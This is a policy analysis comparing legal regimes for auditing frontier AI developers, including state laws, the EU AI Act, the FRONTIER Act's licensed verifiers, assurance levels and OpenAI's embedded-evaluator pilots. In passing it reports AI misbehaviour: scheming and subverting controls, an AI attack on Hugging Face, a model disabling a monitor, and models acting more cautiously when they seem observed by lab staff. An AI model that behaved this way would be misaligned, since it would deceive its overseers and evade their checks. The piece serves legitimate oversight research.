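The European Union's AI Act relies on self-attestation for a different group of products. Providers of most "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, can declare their own systems compliant through a procedure called internal control. The table compares the three laws with the parts of an interim scheme.

| Part of the scheme | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU internal control |
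|---|---|---|---|
| Named signatory | None | None, though the developer names three contacts for official questions | The person who signs the declaration of conformity, with their position |
| Claims | The developer's account of ten topics, and summaries for each new model | The same, with the ten topics "in detail" | The system meets the AI Act's requirements |
| Records to keep | Whatever the developer redacted from published documents, for five years | The same | The technical file and the declaration, for ten years |
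| What officials can see | Summaries of internal-use risk, and incident reports | The same, plus the disclosure statement | The whole file, if they ask for it |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The main thing missing from the state laws is a requirement to keep an evidence file. A California developer must keep the passages it blacked out of its published documents, but the section doesn't require it to keep the test logs behind them. Fennick could publish a summary, delete the raw answers and leave an investigator with little to examine. Neither state requires an executive to declare that the company complied overall. Staying silent wouldn't fully protect Fennick, though, because breaking its own framework is a violation in both states.

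Legislators also weakened California's penalties before passing the law. A California State Assembly analysis shows that amendments added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the maximum at $1 million and allows only the attorney general to sue.

The European procedure, called internal control, is closer to a full scheme. The provider checks that its quality-management system complies with the Act, that its technical file shows the AI system meets requirements such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight, and that it designed the system as the file describes. It then signs a declaration taking sole responsibility. Certain biometric systems and many AI systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Frontier models have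 separate duties under the Act, so internal control is a precedent for self-attestation, but Fennick's models don't have to follow it.

The EU's lawmakers limited outside assessment for a reason similar to BSA's. The Act's preamble says it should stay limited "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers have experience of product safety and these systems carry different risks. The European Commission can later move most of the systems to outside assessment, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. An interim scheme needs this kind of review, but the Act sets no date for it.

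Providers don't have to sign these declarations yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. An amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and postponed the duties for systems built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards were late. The shortage of standards affects self-attestation too, because an executive can't confidently declare that a system is accurate enough when nobody has settled how accurate it must be.

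### What Virginia and Connecticut have to find out

CCIA praised Virginia and Connecticut for studying verification before requiring it. Virginia's original Senate bill would have gone beyond a study by letting private bodies apply to a state agency for a licence to assess AI as independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to VPAP's *VITA; artificial intelligence, framework, independent verification organizations* (2026).

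The legislature turned the bill into a study. Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) assigns it to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a legislative commission, and not to the "Department of Innovation and Technology" that CCIA's letter names. JCOTS must consider:

- the nature and size of the risks from AI in use in Virginia
- whether measurable indicators of those risks exist
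- existing standards for reducing the risks
- current methods of judging whether the precautions work
- what other states do to assess AI against industry standards
- what a system of IVOs would cost the state

If JCOTS recommends such a system, it must also evaluate whether licensing is feasible and whether the Virginia Information Technologies Agency or another agency could run it. Legislators budgeted $25,000 for the work (Virginia General Assembly, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). The report was due on November 1, 2026, but JCOTS scheduled its last meeting of the year for three days after that deadline (JCOTS, 2026).

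The list doesn't include CCIA's first question, whether qualified auditors exist. The study also concerns whether AI models meet standards for preventing injury and property damage, not whether a developer kept its published promises. If JCOTS concluded that nobody can measure the risks well, that would be a serious problem for an IVO but would matter much less to an Illinois auditor comparing the date of a test with the date of a release.

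The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) combines a study with a trial. Section 18 creates a working group with 16 voting members, including academics and representatives of industry and labour, which must report by February 1, 2027. The group must evaluate the laws that create IVOs and make recommendations about them. It also has many other tasks, including proposals for a technology court and for regulating general-purpose models, so it may not get far with verification.

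The trial in Section 33 begins on July 1, 2027. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs, and developers can choose whether to seek verification. Each applicant must name the risks it will check, define an acceptable level for each one, and propose measurable targets. It must also describe its methods, its staff's qualifications and its policies on conflicts of interest. The department can suspend an IVO if its process proves ineffective or misleading.

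The department must evaluate the pilot and recommend legislation by December 31, 2028. A policy institute at the University of Connecticut develops the evaluation criteria, which may include whether the pilot met its targets, how much industry participated, how well the standards worked, and whether the state should make the programme permanent. The institute reports to legislators by January 31, 2029, and the pilot ends on June 30, 2030.

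Connecticut will test verification on volunteers, and a company can use its verification as evidence if someone sues it over an injury. Companies can therefore rely on verification before the state knows whether it is viable, although CCIA's letter gives the opposite impression. The pilot will probably answer more of CCIA's questions than Virginia's study can, because applicants have to show who they are and how they work. But the volunteers may be the developers with the least to hide, so the pilot could make verification look easier than it is. Its results will come a year after the Illinois audit duty begins. If Illinois had waited for them, as CCIA's reasoning suggests it should have, it could hardly have started audits before 2029.

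### Whether standards can form without a duty to use them

Supporters of a mandate reply that the wait for standards might never end, because standards committees will have little auditing practice to learn from while audits are voluntary. NTIA similarly concluded in 2024 that requiring independent evaluations, where warranted, provides a check on false claims and an incentive to build stronger evaluation systems, though it acknowledged the shortage of standards and the costs. One commenter, Protofect, saw few reasons for companies to seek external audits unless the law, clients or partners require them.

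The history of BSA's main example supports this reply, because it shows that audits can be required before much of the system around them exists. Investors relied on mandatory audits for almost seventy years before Congress created the accounting oversight board in 2002, though BSA treats such an overseer as a building block. Congress acted only after Enron collapsed and auditors had missed enormous frauds, so oversight still matters.

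Bos writes that the objectors' complaint is about missing standards, not about the market needing more time. The Illinois law gives nobody the job of writing standards, so a deadline on its own could produce audits without an agreed method. CCIA fears "process for process's sake". BSA points to cybersecurity, where the law generally doesn't require independent audits but companies still buy them, partly because customers want proof that their data is safe. Those audits use two established standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

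Cybersecurity shows that standards can form without a legal duty, but it is weaker evidence that they would form for catastrophic risk. A hospital that uses Fennick's software would suffer if Fennick leaked its patients' records, so it has a strong reason to ask for a security audit. It has much less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen, because most of the harm would fall on people who aren't Fennick's customers.

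Lawmakers can also create an audit duty and work on standards at the same time. Fathom, a group that advocates independent verification, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that Anthropic considers self-assessment "not enough" and wants qualified outside evaluators, along with work on standards, licensing and pooled funding. California has begun to act on the certification complaint. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), its legislature has passed a bill requiring the state to certify IVOs by January 2028, the month the Illinois audit duty begins. Illinois auditors won't need a California certificate, but a developer worried about proving its auditor is competent might well prefer one who has it.

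The disagreement about timing is no reason to delay the evidence file, because auditors can't examine records that nobody kept. If Fennick deletes its 2027 test logs, an auditor in 2030 will have great difficulty establishing what Fennick tested, even if the profession has excellent standards by then.

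## The case for licensing auditors before relying on them

Advocates of licensing agree with the trade groups that almost any firm can now call itself an AI auditor. They want the government to decide who may do the job. Officials would set a goal, such as keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low, and private independent verification organizations (IVOs) would each propose a way to check whether a developer meets it. The government would license the IVOs with convincing proposals and revoke the licences of any that did poor work.

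Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the fullest case for this. He argues that safety tests written into a statute would soon be out of date, whereas an IVO can change its methods as models change. He also expects the scheme to attract people with relevant experience, such as former AI company engineers and insurance industry veterans. Each IVO would build a track record, and developers would avoid the slow or incompetent ones, though they might also avoid the strict ones.

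If auditors were licensed, Fennick, the invented developer, would also know which firms it may hire and would no longer have to guess whether the attorney general would accept its choice.

### From "regulatory markets" to a federal bill

King traces the idea to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI, in which licensed private regulators compete to meet objectives the government sets. The nonprofit Fathom developed the IVO version and promotes it to legislators around the country. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations, including frontier developers.

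California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was an early attempt to put the idea into law. The 2025 version would have had the attorney general approve private certifiers and let developers choose whether to seek a certificate. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries its model caused. That defence would have given developers a reason to seek a certificate, but a careless certifier could have weakened an injured person's case.

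The federal version would instead be compulsory. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), defined a single "audit and assessment", in which a licensed IVO would check whether a developer had complied with the law and whether its safeguards were adequate. It set the threshold for a "large" developer at $500 million in annual revenue, as Illinois does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would have analysed the IVOs' reports. King says the draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

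King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter protesting the draft's plan to override state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override, dropped most of the rest of the draft, and introduced what remained in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They also split the IVO's work into two jobs, only one of which requires a licence.

### The two checks in the FRONTIER Act

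The FRONTIER Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires a compliance audit under Section 4(c) and an adequacy assessment under Section 5.

| | Compliance audit, Section 4(c) | Adequacy assessment, Section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months |
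| Who does the work | A third party with "demonstrated competence" but no licence | A licensed IVO |
| What it examines | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough |
| When the duty starts | One year after enactment | One year after the government first licenses an IVO with capacity to take a client |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

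A company that qualifies later has 90 days to hire an examiner. The largest developers need both checks.

The federal bill's spending test would require audits of some companies that Illinois would miss, such as a developer with $400 million in annual revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. But King points out that a laboratory that spends far more than $10 billion before it sells anything would face neither check, because a company has to meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds. He also objects that officials may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that learns to build equally dangerous models with less computing could fall outside the law.

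Section 4(c) copies much of the Illinois audit clause, including its description of a competent auditor. But it explicitly gives the auditor access to personnel and systems, which the Illinois clause doesn't mention. Federal officials would also write minimum requirements for frameworks, so the auditor would check the developer against more than the promises it chose for itself. The redaction clauses are muddled. Two give officials only a redacted audit report, while a more general one requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication.

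The IVO's position is stronger. It can demand unredacted materials, and any security restrictions must be "narrowly tailored". It must disclose in its report any important limits the developer placed on its access. The report goes to the developer and the government at the same time, so the formal process gives the developer no chance to ask for a gentler draft before officials see the findings.

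An IVO may subcontract parts of the work to specialists, who must meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, but it stays responsible for the whole assessment. This partly answers Buck's complaint that running tests and weighing evidence take different skills, because a biology laboratory could run the tests while the IVO decides what they show about the company.

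Suppose Fennick has grown into a very large developer, and its IVO reports that the bioweapons safeguards are too weak. Fennick has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Fennick must send the government a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO later learns something that invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it must report that within seven days.

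But the bill doesn't itself require Fennick to follow the recommendations, although the regulations could. The IVO also can't stop a release. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model by emergency order. For anything less urgent, Fennick could keep selling the model while it argues with the IVO.

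### How the bill treats readiness

The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage of auditors in its rules for adequacy assessments, but not in its rules for compliance audits. Suppose the bill became law on March 1, 2027. Large developers would have to hire a compliance auditor by March 1, 2028, even if no good ones existed. If the Commerce Department licensed the first IVO on January 1, 2028, very large developers would have until January 1, 2029 to hire one. If it never licensed an IVO, the Section 5 duty would never begin.

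There is a reasonable argument for treating compliance audits differently from adequacy assessments, since many more firms could learn to do the audits. But the Section 4(c) auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, and no authority would have approved the auditor or written standards for its work. The trade groups' objections to the Illinois law therefore apply almost unchanged to this half of the bill.

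The start date for IVO assessments is also a problem, because the clock starts when one licensed IVO has room for "an engagement", which could mean a single client. If five companies were very large and the only IVO could handle one of them, the other four would be in breach a year later. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million over a year. The bill doesn't prevent the attorney general from suing a company that had nobody to hire, though in practice that might not happen. It would be better to start the duty when licensed IVOs have enough capacity for all the companies that need one.

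The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take on and what keeps others out of the market. But a finding that capacity was too low wouldn't pause the duty.

Officials who disliked the scheme could also block it by licensing nobody. Congress could prevent this by setting a date after which very large developers would need some other outside assessment if no IVO had a licence.

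### What "acceptable" means and who decides

The IVO must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The bill sets no maximum probability for such an incident and no method for comparing benefits with deaths.

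For example, suppose Fennick's model produces benefits worth $10 billion a year, and an IVO estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that the model helps someone kill 10,000 people, or ten expected deaths a year. At about $13 million per life, roughly the value American transport officials use, the expected cost is $130 million a year and the model passes easily. A second IVO accepts the same probability but thinks the attack would start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected cost is now $130 billion a year, and the model fails badly. Neither IVO has good data on such attacks, so the result depends mostly on their guesses about the worst case.

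The test can also be too lenient when the estimates are right. Suppose Fennick could add a $2 million filter that would halve the risk the first IVO estimated. The benefits already outweigh the risk, so the test doesn't require the filter. The IVO's report has to list the corrective actions "necessary to achieve" acceptable levels, and the filter isn't one of them. A rule that developers must take any precaution worth its cost would be stricter. It might also be easier to apply, because the IVO could compare individual safeguards without first estimating all of a model's possible benefits.

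The IVO makes the first decision about what is acceptable. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses IVOs, writes minimum requirements for assessments, and decides which methods are good enough for a licence. The Under Secretary can also later conclude that models an IVO approved were not acceptable. Bos's question about whether a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe is reasonable was a weak objection to the Illinois audit, but someone would have to answer it under this licensing system.

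### Whether officials could judge an IVO's plan

Licensing is attractive partly because the government lacks experts, but it needs experts to choose the licensees. An applicant must submit a plan that covers its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them current, how it will prescribe and check corrective action, its subcontractors, and its staff's technical qualifications. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation in the models the applicant assesses.

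An applicant's testing plan is hard to judge. An applicant might propose to give biology students laboratory tasks, with half the students using Fennick's model and half using only a search engine, and to fail the model if it raises the success rate by more than ten percentage points. To approve this plan, an official has to know whether the tasks resemble the hard parts of making a weapon, whether students are a fair stand-in for attackers, and why the limit is ten points instead of three. An official who can't answer these questions may approve whichever plan looks most professional.

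The office would also have to work quickly, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the rules for frameworks, for licensing IVOs, and for deciding when a change to a model or framework counts as significant. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the position is created by a single line in the definitions. The bill authorises no money for the office beyond fees that cover the cost of registering developers. The judgements involved in the rulemaking are among the hardest in the field, though the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow".

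The bill lets the Under Secretary consult expert panels on particular catastrophic risks before granting or revoking a licence. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, which could supply shared measurement methods while other officials handled licensing. Both would help, especially if the panels included people who had run such tests.

Officials could learn more by testing applicants than by reading their plans. They could build a mock developer with planted faults, such as a missing test record or a safeguard that fails against a known attack, and see how many each applicant found. Regulators of medical laboratories similarly require laboratories to analyse samples whose contents the examiner already knows. An official needs much less expertise to count the faults an applicant missed than to judge its methods in the abstract. However, experts would have to design the mock developer,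 and the test would reveal little about whether applicants could find faults that nobody had thought to plant.

### Whether losing a licence deters in time

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding that:

- its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- it has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work
- a change has compromised its independence from the AI industry
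- models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation
- new technology has made its methods obsolete
- it has broken its other duties under Section 5

An IVO can keep its licence after a model falls short if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a good reason to document the problems they find. It could also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

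A careless IVO faces almost no other consequences. The bill sets no fines for IVOs and protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed while licensed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity goes well beyond the good-faith protection that Brundage and colleagues recommended, because it also covers ordinary carelessness. The compliance auditors under Section 4(c), who have less money at stake and less guidance, get no protection.

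So deterrence depends heavily on revocation, which works poorly if officials discover bad work only after a disaster. Suppose an IVO can save $5 million a year by doing shallow assessments, and its licence is worth $100 million in future profits. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that a disaster exposes the shallow work, the expected annual loss is $1 million, so the IVO still comes out ahead. If officials check enough assessments to have a 10 percent chance of catching it each year, the expected loss rises to $10 million and careful work becomes more profitable.

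Officials can revoke an IVO's licence because the models it approved are too risky, even if nobody has been hurt. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. Whether the threat of revocation works probably depends on how often the Under Secretary orders these assessments. The bill sets no minimum number, and an office with few staff might order them rarely.

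Officials may also hesitate to revoke a licence when there are few IVOs. If Commerce had licensed only two and revoked one licence, the remaining IVO might be unable to take on the other's clients, and the bill gives those clients no grace period to find a replacement. Officials would be tempted to issue a warning instead. The regulations could create milder penalties, such as a ban on new clients, which would be more credible because officials could impose them without removing an IVO from the market.

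Even prompt revocation does nothing about a dangerous model that is already on sale. Dealing with such a model depends on the Secretary's emergency powers. The Secretary can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without notice if the danger is too urgent, and a final order lasting 90 days, which is renewable. A developer that disobeys faces penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. These powers are much better suited to preventing harm than the licensing rules, provided somebody notices the danger and tells the Secretary.

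### An oversight board for auditors

The main rival design is a supervisory body for AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The accounting board's inspectors select some of each firm's finished audits and read the working papers to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their conclusions. They inspect the firms with the most listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The board can fine a firm, cancel its registration or bar an individual from the profession.

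The two designs catch different failures because an official who licenses an IVO reviews its plan, while an inspector reviews the work it did. If an IVO promised to interview twenty of Fennick's engineers and spoke to four, the plan would still look excellent, but an inspector could find the shortfall in the working papers without knowing any biology. Judging whether the IVO asked the right questions takes the same expertise under either design.

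A common rulebook should also make different auditors' findings easier to compare. But a board might set its standards while the methods are still immature, and auditors would then keep following the rulebook after better methods had appeared. King raises this objection to writing technical standards into law, although a board can revise its rules much faster than Congress can amend a statute.

Scale is a more practical difficulty. Thousands of listed companies share the cost of the accounting board, whereas a board for frontier AI might supervise a few audit firms with perhaps a dozen clients between them. It would also compete with those firms for specialists. A small inspection team inside the Commerce Department would probably be a better start. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require routine inspections of IVOs, but the Under Secretary's power to regulate them seems broad enough to allow such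 inspections. The gap is larger for compliance auditors, because the bill doesn't provide for licensing them before they start or inspecting them after they finish.

### The bill in December 2026

H.R. 9925 had six sponsors, three from each party, when the U.S. House of Representatives referred it to two committees on July 23. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI models. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, according to Targeted News Service.

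*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by December 4, Trahan had a revised bill, but Obernolte was no longer formally on it. The revised version still relies on IVOs, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

The July bill won over some people who had disliked the June draft. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called the June draft "net-negative as written" and the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Rep. Lori Trahan's office says Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, backed the bill after the sponsors narrowed its effect on state laws. OpenAI, which supported the Illinois law, also supports the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute that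 Miles Brundage founded, praised its "strong auditing provisions" but still wanted improvements, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, which collects congressional press releases.

Several critics focused on what the sponsors had removed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers had no avenue for reporting violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes more precisely that anyone can report a safety incident to the Under Secretary through the bill's confidential channel, but the July text omits the June draft's protections for employees who do. The omission also matters for IVOs, because an engineer may be the only person willing to tell them about a model missing from the company's list.

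The July text also only partly meets Germer's wish for records made during testing. It requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but it doesn't require developers to log each test as it happens. The Under Secretary could add a logging rule to the minimum requirements for frameworks.

Hashim and colleagues compare Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two new rival bills. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would also use IVOs but would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models directly against federal safety standards. If the government has to recruit experts to judge IVOs anyway, perhaps those experts should examine the models themselves. That would take many more experts,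 however, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

Developers may have to choose auditors well before any of these bills passes. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, although no federal licence for such auditors exists.

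## Whether enough qualified auditors exist, and how much they can see

Several organisations can already do part of an audit of a frontier developer, although the trade groups say that nobody can credibly audit one. Hardly anyone has tried to do a full audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier auditing as they define it did not yet exist, and that most outside evaluators saw no more of a model than an ordinary user does. Access has improved since then, mostly through small pilots whose limits the developer largely sets.

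### Who could do the work

Specialist research groups have the most experience testing frontier models. METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can finish on their own, and Apollo Research looks for "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI had outside groups test the model's autonomy, tendency to deceive, hacking skills and ability to plan laboratory work. These model evaluations could show what GPT-5 was able to do, but not whether OpenAI had followed its own framework.

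*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that outsiders also often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that testing this late could not have caught an incident in which OpenAI's AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble began much earlier in development. METR has moved furthest beyond testing by using internal information to review Anthropic's own accounts of its risks.

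Government institutes have tested more companies' models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, is probably the largest group of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues report that a few government collaborations gave testers unusually deep access, including to models' written reasoning and internal company documents. But these institutes mainly study what models can do and how well safeguards work, and a developer can't hire one to check whether it kept its promises. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that most governments could recruit and keep enough experts to audit the whole industry.

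Accounting and security firms know how to check a company's promises by sampling records and interviewing staff, and they sign opinions that other people rely on. Schellman, a security-assessment firm, certified Anthropic's management system for AI in January 2025. This involved examining the company's processes rather than testing its models for dangerous abilities. In *Schellman CEO*, the firm's chief executive, Desai (2026), also points to a joint product from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The product combines an ordinary security examination with technical tests that AIUC repeats every quarter. Desai sells this sort of work, so she has an interest in expanding the market, but she concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

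New bodies such as AVERI add less auditing capacity than their prominence suggests. AVERI led the work on the assurance levels and promotes auditing, but it is a research and policy institute and does not hire out audit teams.

A full audit would therefore need people from several of these groups. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a job that none of its members understands. That seems too strict for a compliance audit, where one engineer could probably explain the release system to several accountants. It is more reasonable for an adequacy assessment, which might need a biologist, a security engineer and someone who has trained large models.

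### What OpenAI's outside assessors can see

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" the same day. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, lists four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

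Apollo Research has the assignment most like an audit. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developer's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, monitoring records and researchers who can explain them.

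METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar faults. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the laboratory can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models and ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it fits the Frontier Model Forum's idea of "supplementation" better than any definition of an audit.

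None of the four assignments is a compliance audit of OpenAI's framework, and all are narrow. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

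The restrictions on talking to staff may matter more than those on data. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

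If an engineer notices a model disabling a monitor and mentions it to a colleague in a message but never files a report, Apollo could search the official records for months without finding the incident. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. The pilots deserve some credit, because no law forced OpenAI to run them and the assessors may describe the limits they worked under. But the assessors' access fell well short of the employee-like access that was promised.

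Even an auditor with plenty of access may not see a model's normal behaviour. In August, Transluce found that frontier models act somewhat differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models. An auditor could reduce the problem by studying records of real use as well as its own tests, which is another reason to want access to a developer's logs.

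### What each AI Assurance Level can rule out

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) connect what an auditor sees to what it can reasonably conclude. The table's cost estimates are very uncertain, and the dates are from January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can see | What it still takes on trust | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's reasoning; some documents and key staff | Nearly everything the company states | Now |
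| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, any decision, all relevant staff, and continuous monitoring data | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
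| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves and inspections at short notice | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, basic failures in safeguards, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. An AAL-1 auditor should notice if a well-known trick could get past the bioweapons filter at Fennick, the invented developer. The auditor would learn much less about whether Fennick's engineers follow the written procedure, because most of the auditor's information comes from Fennick. The audit's conclusion covers a single system and can go out of date quickly.

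An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It can remove every safeguard to see what the model does without them. It can also take a statistical signature of the model's behaviour to confirm that Fennick's customers are using the version it examined. This should expose cherry-picked test results and procedures that exist only on paper, at least in the parts of the company the auditor samples. The auditor could still miss a problem in a department it didn't sample, or a model that Fennick had trained in secret.

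Auditors would find a secret model mostly by accounting for computing power. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so if an AAL-3 auditor can match Fennick's chip use to its known projects, a big undisclosed training run would show up as chip time that those projects don't explain. The auditor would also review major decisions as Fennick made them, rather than reconstruct them months later. Fennick could still defeat the audit by corrupting the monitoring itself, though this would take an elaborate deception.

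AAL-4 is designed for the possibility that a company tries that. Several teams that share no tools or suppliers would check one another's results, visit data centres at short notice and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control, and suggest that such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China. Illinois doesn't need audits this extensive to check whether a company tested a model before releasing it.

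Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1, the highest level in practice when they wrote, as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Some of the access in the OpenAI pilots, such as training records and unreleased models, resembles AAL-2, but the assessors see too little of the company to reach AAL-2 conclusions about it.

### What the White House accord settles

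On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls, and have an independent board committee oversee everyone involved. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

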